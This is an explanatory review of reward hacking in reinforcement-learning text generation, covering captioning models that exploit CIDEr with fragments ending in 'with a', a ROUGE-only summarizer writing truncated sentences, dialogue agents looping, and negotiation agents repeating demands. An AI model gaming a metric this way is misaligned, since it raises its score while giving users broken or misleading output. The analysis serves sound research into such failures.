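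Even with the fix, guessing can still raise the score. In the last column, the caption with the wrong noun scores higher than the one that stops at "horse". Some of the published captions from the corrected models fit this pattern. For a photograph of a car standing in water, the best self-critical model wrote "a red car is in the water with a city", while the likelihood model wrote "a red car parked on the side of a body of water". The photograph comes from a set of deliberately odd scenes, so it is only weak evidence of how the models described ordinary pictures.

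The same fragments turned up in video captioning. In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017), Phan, Henter and colleagues trained models on a dataset of 10,000 short videos with 20 captions each, and the models wrote captions such as "a woman is talking to a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her". The researchers suspected that word pairs such as "to a" raised the CIDEr reward because they were so common in the reference captions. Following Rennie and colleagues, they included the end-of-sentence token in the scoring, which they say "substantially prevents" incomplete sentences.

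Phan and colleagues also tried likelihood training that weighted each human caption in proportion to its CIDEr agreement with the other captions of the same video. This training could not teach the model to write fragments, because the model only imitated human captions. The weighting raised CIDEr from 47.3 to 49.7 and also improved BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Reinforcement learning on the model's own captions then raised CIDEr to 54.2 but lowered the other three metrics, with BLEU falling from 44.1 to 41.4.

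### How much of the gain came from broken endings

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, counted the broken endings in captions from two self-critical models they had trained on COCO, one with attention and one without. On 5,000 validation images, 46.4% of the captions from the model without attention ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a", as did 43.7% of those from the attention model. None of the captions from the likelihood models used as starting points ended this way. On COCO's server, the attention model's rate was 72.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

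These captions often scored well. "A tall building with a clock tower with a" had a CIDEr score of 160.1, and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" had 146.5, both far above the model's average. To find out what the endings were worth, Guo and colleagues cut them off and scored the captions again. They also trained models under two constraints that ruled such endings out:

| Training | CIDEr, plain | METEOR, plain | CIDEr, attention | METEOR, attention |
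|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 89.8 | 24.2 | 95.1 | 24.8 |
| Self-critical | 101.8 | 24.6 | 105.7 | 25.2 |
| Self-critical, endings removed | 96.1 | 23.9 | 100.8 | 24.1 |
| With four-word constraint | 96.7 | 23.9 | 102.0 | 25.6 |
| With language-model constraint | 99.4 | 24.6 | 105.9 | 25.4 |

Self-critical training raised the plain model's CIDEr score by 12.0 points over likelihood training. Removing the bad endings, which a reader would have to ignore, erased 5.7 of those points, or 48%. The attention model gained 10.6 points and lost 4.9 of them, or 46%, without the bad endings.

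The fragments also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which are overlap metrics like CIDEr. The rise in these scores was therefore not the sign of general improvement that it would normally be. With the endings removed, both models scored lower on METEOR than the likelihood models.

These percentages describe two models and don't show how much self-critical training can raise scores when done properly. Rennie and colleagues improved their simple model by 15.4 CIDEr points with the end token in the reward, more than Guo and colleagues gained with the fragments included. The two groups used different code and settings, so the comparison is rough. Rewarding fragments also gives a model less training in what should follow "with a", and cutting off the fragment afterwards doesn't supply the missing noun.

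### Restricting the choice of words

Guo and colleagues kept the same reward but restricted the words the model could sample during training. They collected every run of four words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. At each step, the model could choose only a word that completed one of these runs, which cut the average number of options from more than 9,000 to 56. Because human captions rarely end in "with a", the model could not end there either. Another version used runs of three words.

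The restriction also made training almost twice as fast. Part of the speedup came from a separate change, in which the model sampled ten captions for each image and learned only from the one with the highest reward.

Four words is a short context, so the researchers also tried a neural language model trained on the COCO captions. It assigned a probability to every possible next word given the whole caption so far, and the captioning model could sample only words whose probability was above a threshold. The threshold started at 0.00005 and doubled with each word, reaching about 0.026 by the tenth. The restriction therefore tightened toward the end of a caption, where the fragments used to appear.

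Both constraints eliminated bad endings. With attention, the language-model version reached a CIDEr score of 105.9 on that test set, slightly above the unconstrained model's 105.7, so removing the broken endings did not lower the score there. On the server leaderboard, however, the unconstrained model, which had 72.7% bad endings, scored 109.3, compared with 104.7 for the four-word version and 104.3 for the language-model version.

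Ten volunteers compared captions from the four-word version and the unconstrained attention model for 200 images, without knowing which model had written which. In 1,000 judgments, they preferred the four-word version 400 times and the unconstrained model 251 times, and rated the two about the same 349 times. The four-word version therefore won 61% of the judgments that expressed a preference. At least five volunteers judged each image, so the judgments are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than 1,000 independent judgments would be.

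The margin is small for a model that removed an error from at least four captions out of ten. The volunteers made one overall choice, so naming the right objects may have made up for a broken ending. The test also didn't include the unconstrained captions with their endings cut off, so it can't separate the effect of the endings from the other differences between the models.

### Why the endings came back

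The end-token fix was in print by 2017, when Phan and colleagues cited it. A year later, Guo and colleagues reported bad endings in nearly half of their captions. They cited the self-critical paper but attributed the problem to the reward in general and did not mention scoring the end token. The most likely explanation is that their reward left it out, but this can't be confirmed from the paper.

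The strongest evidence for that explanation came five years later, in *A Request for Clarity over the End of Sequence Token* (2023). Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi trained the same captioning model with and without the end token in the reward, from four random starting points. Without the token, 49.6% of the test captions ended in fragments, close to the rates in Guo's paper, and nine out of ten of those fragments ended in "a". The average CIDEr-D score was 130.9 without the token and 128.9 with it. Cutting off the fragments lowered the 130.9 to 127.3, which is below 128.9, so the model that had learned to write them was also a little worse at the rest of the caption.

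Guo and colleagues started from a public code repository that Luo maintained. Hu and colleagues inspected a later version and found that it did score the end token. It remains unclear whether the 2018 version also did, or whether Guo and colleagues changed that part of the code.

For the fix to work, the end token has to be included both in the table of n-gram weights, computed in advance from the references, and in the reward calculation. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations, and fragments disappeared only when both included the token. Rennie and colleagues had added a further condition, that the reward must apply to the first end token in the sample. Otherwise, the model gets no credit for finishing and produces run-on sentences.

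By then the omission had become common. Hu and colleagues looked for the code of 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022. Twelve scored the end token, eight left it out, and for five they could find no code. The sample was not random, but only one of the twelve systems from 2018 to 2020 left the token out, compared with seven of the thirteen from 2021 and 2022. Shared code may explain part of the increase, since Hu and colleagues list the same repository for two of the eight.

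Competition may also be part of the explanation. When Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet, a leading model of 2019, without the end token, its score rose from 127.6 to 131.0, close to the 131.8 that X-Transformer, a leading model of 2020, scored with the token. A researcher who knew about the problem had to choose between clean captions and a competitive score, while one who didn't would see only that one version of the code scored higher. Hu and colleagues describe both situations, but they did not ask the developers of the eight systems which applied to them. The problem was also hard to spot in published examples, because half of an affected model's captions are complete and a paper prints only a few.

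To fix this, they wrote a small software library that generates a label showing how a system handled the end token, so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. Researchers have since used the same token to control length on purpose. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) trains image-captioning models to give the end token a lower probability, with no other reward, so that their captions are longer and more detailed.

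### A better metric and worse grammar

If CIDEr rewarded fragments because it counts word sequences, a metric that compares meaning, such as *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), might be a remedy. SPICE parses the caption and the references into scene graphs, which record the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red bus on a street" yields four facts: there is a bus, there is a street, the bus is red, and the bus is on the street. The score is the F1 of the match between the caption's facts and those in the references (*Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages*, 2025). When Anderson and colleagues ranked captioning systems on COCO, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgment, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr.

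Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used SPICE as a reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* and got ungrammatical, repetitive captions. One describes a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus on". The four SPICE-trained captions in the paper are all exactly 30 words long because the researchers cut off the output at that length, before the model had produced an end token. The captions that stop after "with a" break off for a different reason.

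The formula permits this behaviour because it treats the facts as a set. Repeating a phrase adds nothing to the set and so does not lower precision, while each new phrase might add a fact that the references contain. Word order matters only where the parser needs it to recover the facts.

Liu and colleagues argued that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and that people should also like the captions that get high scores. SPICE met only the first condition, which explains how it could fail as a reward despite its correlation of 0.88. That correlation came from systems that had not trained on SPICE.

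Their solution was SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight, so that CIDEr's matching of word sequences keeps the captions grammatical. They also changed the training method so that the model completed the caption several times from each word, and the average score of the completions became that word's reward. This was more stable than MIXER, which they had to run ten times with different settings to get its best result.

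Three people then rated each caption for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent. For the likelihood model, 38% of the captions were rated better than bad. A model trained on a mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE did significantly better ($p = 0.003$), and the SPIDEr model beat that one by about four percentage points ($p = 0.014$), even though it scored lower on every metric in the mix. Human captions, which the raters judged separately, reached 87%.

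The ratings are good evidence that reward training made captions more accurate, and that a higher score on the standard metrics didn't guarantee better captions. They are weaker evidence about grammar, because the definitions given to raters covered whether a caption describes the main objects and events correctly, specifically and completely, but not whether it is well formed. Liu and colleagues also left the SPICE-trained model out of this test because its captions were so plainly poor, which means we don't know how much its grammar would have lowered its ratings.

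SPIDEr did not replace CIDEr as the usual reward. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall results, but that training with SPIDEr took longer because SPICE is very slow to compute.

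## 2017: summaries with the highest ROUGE and the lowest readability

The translation and headline experiments of 2015 and 2016 trained models to write single sentences, and where people judged the results, they gave one overall verdict. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to write news summaries of several sentences, and had people rate how readable each summary was separately from how well it covered the article. They trained the model on the ROUGE reward both with and without a likelihood loss. The version trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings.

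### One summarizer, three kinds of training

The main dataset was CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short human-written summaries. It had 287,113 training examples and 11,490 test examples. Paulus and colleagues cut the articles to 800 tokens and the summaries to 100, which left averages of 632 and 53 tokens. The summaries were about five times as long as the headlines in Ranzato's experiments.

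Earlier encoder-decoder models often repeated themselves when they wrote texts of this length, and much of the new design addressed that problem. One change concerned the attention over the article. Let $e_{ti}$ be the raw attention score of source word $i$ at output step $t$. From the second step on, the model divides the exponential of that score by the sum of the word's earlier ones:

$$e'_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \exp(e_{ji})}.$$

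A source word whose raw score never changed got a value of 1 at the second step, 1/2 at the third and 1/3 at the fourth, so the model's attention shifted to other parts of the article. The decoder could also attend to its own earlier states, which carried information about what it had written. At test time only, the beam search gave zero probability to any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary, because human summaries in the data almost never repeat one. The model could also copy words straight from the article, which helped with names and rare words.

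Paulus and colleagues first trained this model on likelihood. At a quarter of the steps, they fed it its own previous word instead of the reference's to reduce exposure bias. They then trained two more versions, both starting from the best likelihood model. One used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the only reward. The other used a mixed objective that combined the same reward with the likelihood loss, because the researchers expected that learning to predict human text would keep the summaries natural.

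They picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters saw each article with the human summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 on relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article) and, separately, on readability (how well written it is). The table shows the average ratings for these articles and the ROUGE scores for the full test set. Its first row is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

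| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points and lowered readability by 2.58 points. Paulus and colleagues reported that the most common fault in these summaries was short, truncated sentences towards the end. Relevance also fell, by 0.82 points, although a summary that shares more words with the reference might be expected to cover the article better. Raters may have marked broken summaries down on both scales, because it is hard to credit the content of a sentence that stops halfway. The drop in relevance is therefore weaker evidence of lost content than the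 drop in readability is of bad writing.

The mixed version kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the highest ratings of the three. It also scored slightly higher on ROUGE-2 than the reward-only version. The reward-only version may have had no lead on ROUGE-2 because isolated words can match the reference individually but rarely form matching pairs.

The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for the ratings, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two versions' averages would then have a standard error of 0.13 if all 500 ratings of each version were independent, or 0.28 if the five raters of each summary always agreed. The readability drop of 2.58 is at least nine times the standard error in either case. The mixed version's lead over the likelihood version, 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance,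 is only one to two and a half times the standard error. The ratings are therefore strong evidence that the reward alone damaged the writing and that the likelihood loss prevented the damage, but weak evidence that the mixed version wrote better summaries than plain likelihood training did.

The abstract does not mention the damage to readability. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model", then that human evaluation found "higher quality summaries", but the two results come from different versions of the model. The reward-only version scored 41.16, while the human evaluation result is for the mixed version, which scored 39.87. Paulus and colleagues kept both sentences when the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018.

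### A summary that ends in "And"

The paper prints all three summaries of one test article about the Formula 1 driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a fault in his car. The likelihood summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 41.58, the mixed one 44.00 and the reward-only one 50.00. The reward-only summary opens with two complete sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. Then it starts to break up and ends: "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ."

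The table shows where the 50 points came from. It divides the summary into three parts and counts the words in each that match the human summary, treating "race" and "races" as the same word. The last column gives the ROUGE-1 score the summary would have received if it had ended after that part. By this count, which is not in the paper, the full summary scores 50.9. That is close to the published score, and the difference probably comes from how the researchers split the text into tokens.

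| Part of the summary | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete sentences | 28 | 13 | 29.2 |
| "Button has out-qualified" to "Lewis Hamilton has" | 14 | 13 | 50.5 |
| "In 11 races" to "And" | 11 | 3 | 50.9 |

The notorious ending added almost nothing to the score, because its three matching words barely offset the eight that didn't match. The middle has as many matches as the two complete sentences, in half as many words. It reads, "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." These are pieces of the article's sentence about Hamilton, who had out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg at every race that season. The human summary contains nearly the same sentence, so 13 of the 14 words match. A reader would conclude that Button finished ahead of Rosberg at Bahrain, but Button didn't start that race.

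A correct summary could have scored higher on ROUGE-1. If this one had continued after its second sentence with the article's own sentence about Hamilton and Rosberg, all 16 words of that sentence would have matched and the score would have been 55.2. The policy had found summaries that scored better than the likelihood model's, but not the best ones it could have produced. In this example, the problem with ROUGE-1 was that it did not penalise broken sentences, so the policy could raise its score with fragments that contained matching words.

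The two other summaries also have errors. The likelihood version includes "The Briton." as a complete sentence, so the model could already write fragments before reward training began. The mixed version has no fragments, but it calls Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense in Formula 1. One example can't show how often such errors occurred. Readability scores don't measure whether a summary is true, and nothing else the raters scored measured it directly.

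### When one more word pays

Paulus and colleagues describe the fragments without working out why they are compatible with a high score. The following derivation is not theirs, but it needs only the definition of F1, the form of ROUGE they report for this dataset and presumably the one they used as the reward. If a summary has $c$ tokens, the reference has $r$ and $m$ of them match, precision is $m/c$, recall is $m/r$ and

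$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Now let the policy add one token that has a probability $p$ of producing another match. The length grows by one in any case, and the expected number of matches grows by $p$, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1'] = \frac{2(m+p)}{c+r+1}.$$

This is higher than the old score when $(m+p)(c+r) > m(c+r+1)$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A 50-token summary with 20 matches against a 53-token reference, the average length in the dataset, has an F1 of 0.388. Adding a token raises the expected score if the token's chance of matching is above 0.194. With a chance of 0.3, the expected score rises to 0.390. The token will probably miss, but a miss lowers the score by only 0.004, while a match raises it by 0.015. A policy that maximizes this score should therefore keep adding words as long as each has a better than one-in-five chance of matching,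 even when there is nothing left to report.

The threshold applies to each word separately, which favours fragments over sentences. Suppose the policy could add an eight-word sentence in which two words each have a 0.5 chance of matching and the other six each have a 0.1 chance. Adding the whole sentence would raise the expected F1 score from 0.388 to 0.389, while adding only the two likely words would raise it to 0.400. The other six words are needed to make a statement, but including them lowers the expected score.

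Self-critical training passes this preference on to the model. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by a few matches, training also raises the probability of the full stops that cut its sentences short. Common words such as "in" and "and" are likely to match because most references contain them. With ROUGE-L as the reward, a word must also fit the order of the reference, which makes a match less likely, but the threshold is still half the current score.

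The derivation doesn't imply that every policy trained on ROUGE will write fragments. As the Hamilton sentence shows, a complete sentence can score higher than its pieces if the policy can predict which sentence the reference contains. Fragments become the better choice when it can't. This is likely to happen near the end of a summary, where the most obvious content has already been covered and the human writer's remaining choices are hard to guess. That fits the observation that the truncated sentences clustered there.

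Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. Those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended mid-sentence. At a ROUGE-2 score of about 0.16, the threshold is only 0.08, so adding a word raises the expected score if it has a one-in-twelve chance of completing a matching pair. But pairs are also harder to match than single words, so the lower threshold can't by itself explain why ROUGE-2 led to longer summaries than ROUGE-L did. The summaries may have ended abruptly because the model never produced an end token and the length limit cut them off. Captions from the model that Liu and colleagues trained on SPICE broke off at the 30-word limit for that reason. Paulus and colleagues give no ROUGE scores or ratings for the ROUGE-2 version.

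The remedy from image captioning, scoring the end token as a word, would have done little here, because ROUGE doesn't give rare word pairs heavy weights as CIDEr does. Under ROUGE-L, the end token would match in every summary, regardless of the words before it. Under ROUGE-2, a bad ending would add one unmatched pair to about fifty others. The remedy also wouldn't fix broken sentences in the middle of a summary.

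### What the experiment can't settle

All three versions share one architecture, and the paper reports a single result for each, without showing how much the scores vary between training runs or how readability changed during reward training. Stopping the training earlier might have given better writing with a smaller gain in ROUGE. Paulus and colleagues also didn't count the fragments, as Guo and colleagues did for captions a year later, so the average readability score of 4.18 could come from summaries that were all somewhat broken or from a mixture of good and hopeless ones.

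The raters also scored the human summaries, but the paper doesn't report those scores, so the mixed version's 7.04 can't be compared with them. The raters didn't see the three-sentence baseline. On ROUGE-1, that baseline scored nearly two points below the reward-only version and half a point below SummaRuNNer, a contemporary system that picks whole sentences from the article. The baseline would probably have rated well for readability, since professional journalists wrote its sentences. If so, ROUGE would have ranked fragments above clean text for the whole test set, as it did for the Formula 1 article.

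The rule against repeated three-word runs also makes the ratings harder to interpret. It applied to all three versions at test time but not during training, so the raters never saw what the policies would have written without it. The rule may have hidden repetition by the reward-only policy, making it look better than it was. It could also have caused some of the broken sentences. When the rule forbids the policy's preferred next word, the decoder has to choose another, and the policy may not have learned to finish the resulting sentence. Paulus and colleagues didn't compare the versions with and without the rule.

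They repeated the ROUGE part of the experiment on a much larger collection of *New York Times* articles, with 589,284 training examples and summaries that averaged 40 tokens. The attention over earlier output didn't help on this dataset, so they left it out.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| Reward only | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |
| Reward and likelihood | 47.03 | 30.72 | 43.10 |

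On the *Times* articles, the mixed version kept 94% of the gain in ROUGE-1, compared with 55% on CNN/Daily Mail. If the reward-only version's extra points on CNN/Daily Mail came largely from fragments, the much smaller gap here would suggest fewer fragments. The shorter summaries may have left less room for padding, and the higher scores would have raised the threshold for adding another word from about 0.2 to 0.24. But nobody rated these summaries and the paper includes none of them, so the experiment can't show whether the reward-only version's were readable.

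In another comparison, Paulus and colleagues retrained the mixed version on a smaller set of *Times* articles that other researchers had used. They cut each summary to the length of its reference before measuring recall, so fragments beyond that length could not raise the score. The mixed version scored 42.94 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42.2 for the best earlier system, which extracted text from the article. The paper reports this test only for the mixed version, though the reward-only version would have been more interesting to test.

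These gaps limit how far the result generalizes, but they cast little doubt on the result itself, because the same raters scored all three versions on the same articles and the drop in readability is far too large to be noise.

### How later writers describe the case

The reward-only summarizer became a stock example of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without serving the purpose the reward was chosen for. The example spread partly through a public list of such cases that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began compiling in 2018. One copy of the list, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has no entry for ROUGE, and its most recent case dates from 2021. Another copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, includes cases from 2023 and an entry called "ROUGE summarization", attributed to Paulus and colleagues. The case therefore seems to have been added several years after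 the paper came out. The entry describes the behaviour as "ROUGE-only model produced gibberish", but many of the entries that appear in both copies are reworded and shortened in this one, so "gibberish" may not be Krakovna's word.

In *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the AI researcher Lilian Weng lists a summarization model that exploits flaws in ROUGE to get a high score, although its summaries are "barely readable". She doesn't name the source paper in her text, but the description fits this experiment.

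"Barely readable" is a fair description of the second half of the Formula 1 summary, but it is somewhat too strong for the average summary. The average readability score was 4.18, about a third of the way up a scale that starts at 1, while the likelihood version scored 6.76, not quite two thirds of the way up. "Gibberish" is harder to defend, because the same raters gave the same summaries 6.32 for relevance, well above the middle of the scale. They probably wouldn't have scored them that high if most of the text had made no sense.

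Both retellings also leave out the mixed version, which trained on the same ROUGE-L reward, scored higher than the likelihood model on all three ROUGE metrics and received the best ratings in the study. Its results support only the conclusion that ROUGE-L damaged the writing when nothing else in training kept the model's language ordinary. Leaving it out wrongly suggests that ROUGE can't serve as a reward at all.

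The experiment also fits current definitions of reward hacking unusually well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for training that shifts a model towards outputs with a high proxy reward, a measurable score, while the true objective gets worse. The true objective is usually hard to observe, but here the ratings measure it directly, if imperfectly. The reward-only version meets the definition because ROUGE rose while both ratings fell. The mixed version's ratings held steady or rose along with ROUGE, so it doesn't meet the definition.

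Wang and colleagues add that hacking in today's large models rarely looks like a total collapse of the task, and that the model instead learns to produce output that looks good to its evaluator. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, likewise treats the early cases that DeepMind researchers collected as simple ways to game simple metrics, and contrasts them with more deliberate cheating by recent systems. The 2017 summarizer belongs with the simple cases. No one has shown that it had any representation of being evaluated, and a reader could see the fault in its summaries at once.

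## 2016 to 2020: dialogue agents trained on hand-written and task rewards

The source text largely determines what a good translation or summary contains, but a conversation allows a much wider range of good replies. If one friend suggests a movie, the other can agree, refuse or change the subject, and these replies may not share a single word. Researchers who trained dialogue agents by reinforcement learning therefore looked for rewards other than overlap with a reference reply. Some wrote formulas to score replies. Others rewarded the result of the conversation, such as a profitable deal or a correct guess.

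### Why one reference is not enough

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a conversation about seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a model might write "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The model's reply makes sense, but its BLEU score is 0. Several groups were reporting BLEU for chatbots at the time, usually with one reference per conversation, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed with human judgment.

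The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. It paired each conversation with five possible replies: a random message, a reply written by a person, two existing messages picked by retrieval models, and one generated by a neural model. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

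| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words and pairs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When the raters were split into two groups, the groups' scores agreed closely, so a vague question can't explain the low correlations. Even BLEU's better results on Twitter are doubtful. Only four replies had a four-word BLEU score above one billionth, and the ranking of the rest depended on smoothing, which gives slight credit for shorter matches. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words before scoring, the correlation for two-word BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

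With 100 replies per dataset, these estimates are rough. A measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.08 and 0.31, so the Ubuntu result rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. The raters did not judge fluency, because people had written four of the five replies. The results therefore concern whether a reply fits the conversation, and they don't show how the metrics score replies that aren't fluent.

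Scores this low would also make a poor reward, because a sampled reply would beat its baseline mostly through chance matches.

### Three formulas for a good reply

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used rewards that did not compare replies with a reference. They wanted to fix two faults of chatbots trained on likelihood. The models often answered "I don't know", which is common in the training data and fits almost any question. When two of them talked to each other, they got stuck in loops, such as repeatedly exchanging "See you later".

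The reward combined three terms. Let $a$ be the new reply, $q$ the partner's last turn and $a'$ the agent's previous turn. The probabilities $p$ come from a model that is separate from the policy and trained on likelihood.

*Ease of answering* is high if the reply is unlikely to get a dull answer. $S$ is a hand-made list of eight such answers, and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a).$$

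*Information flow* is high if the reply differs from the agent's previous turn. It compares $h_a$ and $h_{a'}$, the network's vector representations of the two turns:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{a'}, h_a).$$

*Semantic coherence* is high if the reply is probable given the conversation so far and if a second model, trained in the opposite direction, can predict the partner's turn from the reply:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q, a') + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{backward}}(q \mid a).$$

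The total reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$. Li and colleagues included the coherence term to prevent replies that earn a high reward but are ungrammatical or irrelevant. Suppose the likelihood model gives each token of a normal reply a probability of 0.2 and each token of a garbled one 0.001. The first half of the coherence term then lowers the garbled reply's total reward by 2.65 relative to the normal one. Garbling might also make the reply less similar to the previous turn, but even a drop in the cosine from 0.5 to 0.05 would add only 0.58. The second half of the term lowers the reward for "I don't know", because the preceding question is hard to predict from that answer.

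The model was trained in three stages. It first learned from about 80 million examples taken from film and television subtitles. It then trained by policy gradient on a score much like the coherence term, with a schedule borrowed from MIXER. In the last stage, two agents talked to each other, at first for two turns and later for up to five. The policy gradient in this stage used the full reward, summed over the conversation.

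Human judges compared the final model with an older system, which generated several replies with a likelihood model and picked one by a score much like the coherence term. For single replies, they preferred the final model 40% of the time and the older system 36%, but they found the final model's replies easier to answer in 52% of cases, against 23% for the older system's. For whole simulated conversations, they preferred the final model 72% of the time and the older system 12%. The older system still had the higher BLEU score, 1.44 against 1.28, which fits the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found.

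The older system used coherence only to choose among finished replies, and Li and colleagues did not train their own model without the coherence term. It therefore isn't clear how much of the readability came from that term and how much from the initial likelihood training. The judges also did not rate grammar separately.

The policy did exploit the other two terms. It often ended a reply with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which makes a dull answer less likely and is probably what the researchers wanted. An unwanted loop also survived training. One agent asks "How old are you?", the other answers "Twelve. What's your name?", the first says "Daniel", and the second asks "How old are you?" again. The information-flow term compares only an agent's current and previous turns, and because the loop has three lines and two speakers, neither agent repeats its own previous turn.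 Li and colleagues blamed the short history that the model considers. They also conceded that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### Negotiating for points

At Facebook AI Research, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents on a reward with no term for language. Two agents see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange messages to divide them. Each agent has its own point values for the items, which total 10 and are hidden from the other agent. After the conversation, each agent separately outputs its own record of the agreed division. If the two records conflict, or if there is no deal, both agents get zero.

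In one negotiation from the paper, a book was worth six points to the agent, a hat four and three balls nothing. The agent insisted on the book and the hat and got all 10 points, while its human opponent took the balls and got six points.

The agents first learned by likelihood from 5,808 negotiations between people. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a token at position $t$ of a dialogue with $T$ tokens was essentially

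$$R(x_t) = 0.95^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu),$$

where $r$ is the agent's points and $\mu$ a running average of past results. Tokens near the end of the dialogue thus got more of the credit or blame.

A reward of this kind can ruin language in a different way from CIDEr or ROUGE. Those metrics could reward fragments, so training pushed the model toward them. In the negotiation game, a garbled message earns no extra points, but it doesn't lose any either if the partner responds to it in the right way. The reward therefore doesn't correct updates that happen to shift the wording away from English. Better scoring can fix a metric that rewards broken text, as the end token did for captions, but a reward that ignores the form of the text needs something else to keep the words tied to their normal use.

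A fixed partner can help keep an agent's language close to human language. When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the language diverged from human language. They mention the divergence in a single sentence, without examples or measurements. It probably happened because two agents that learn together can adapt to each other's odd wording. The researchers therefore trained only one agent and kept the other fixed as a model that imitated people. A strange message to such a partner is unlikely to lead to a good deal. They also made one ordinary likelihood update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

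Perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 with these measures. Lewis and colleagues note that some of that rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Few of the people who later negotiated with the agents seemed to notice they were talking to machines.

Facebook's researchers kept one agent fixed to prevent divergence from English, because people were supposed to bargain with the agents. The paper mentions the divergence only as the reason for this choice. The researchers then finished training, had the agents negotiate with people and released their code and data. A popular press story claimed instead that Facebook shut the agents down because they had invented their own language.

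The gains from training against a fixed partner did not carry over to people. Against the likelihood model, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points, while a second copy of the likelihood model averaged 5.4. Against people, the reward-trained agent averaged 4.3 points and the likelihood model 4.7. The reward-trained agent tended to rephrase the same demand in every turn. The fixed partner often gave in, but people walked away, and 67% of the agent's negotiations with them ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the likelihood model. The paper claims that reinforcement learning beat supervised training in negotiations with people, which is true of completed deals (6.4 points compared with 6.2) but not of all negotiations.

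Some of the damage was to meaning rather than grammar. A version that also simulated the rest of the dialogue before each message often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from human dialogues that these openings usually come just before the end, and so predicted they would help an offer succeed. Each sentence was good English, and a language model might well have given it a high probability.

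### Codes for shapes and colors

Two other 2017 experiments started from symbols with no meaning, so the agents had no English to drift from. The results show how much a task reward leaves undecided. In both experiments, one agent sees an object, and the other has to find out two of its three attributes (shape, color and style) by asking two questions. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects.

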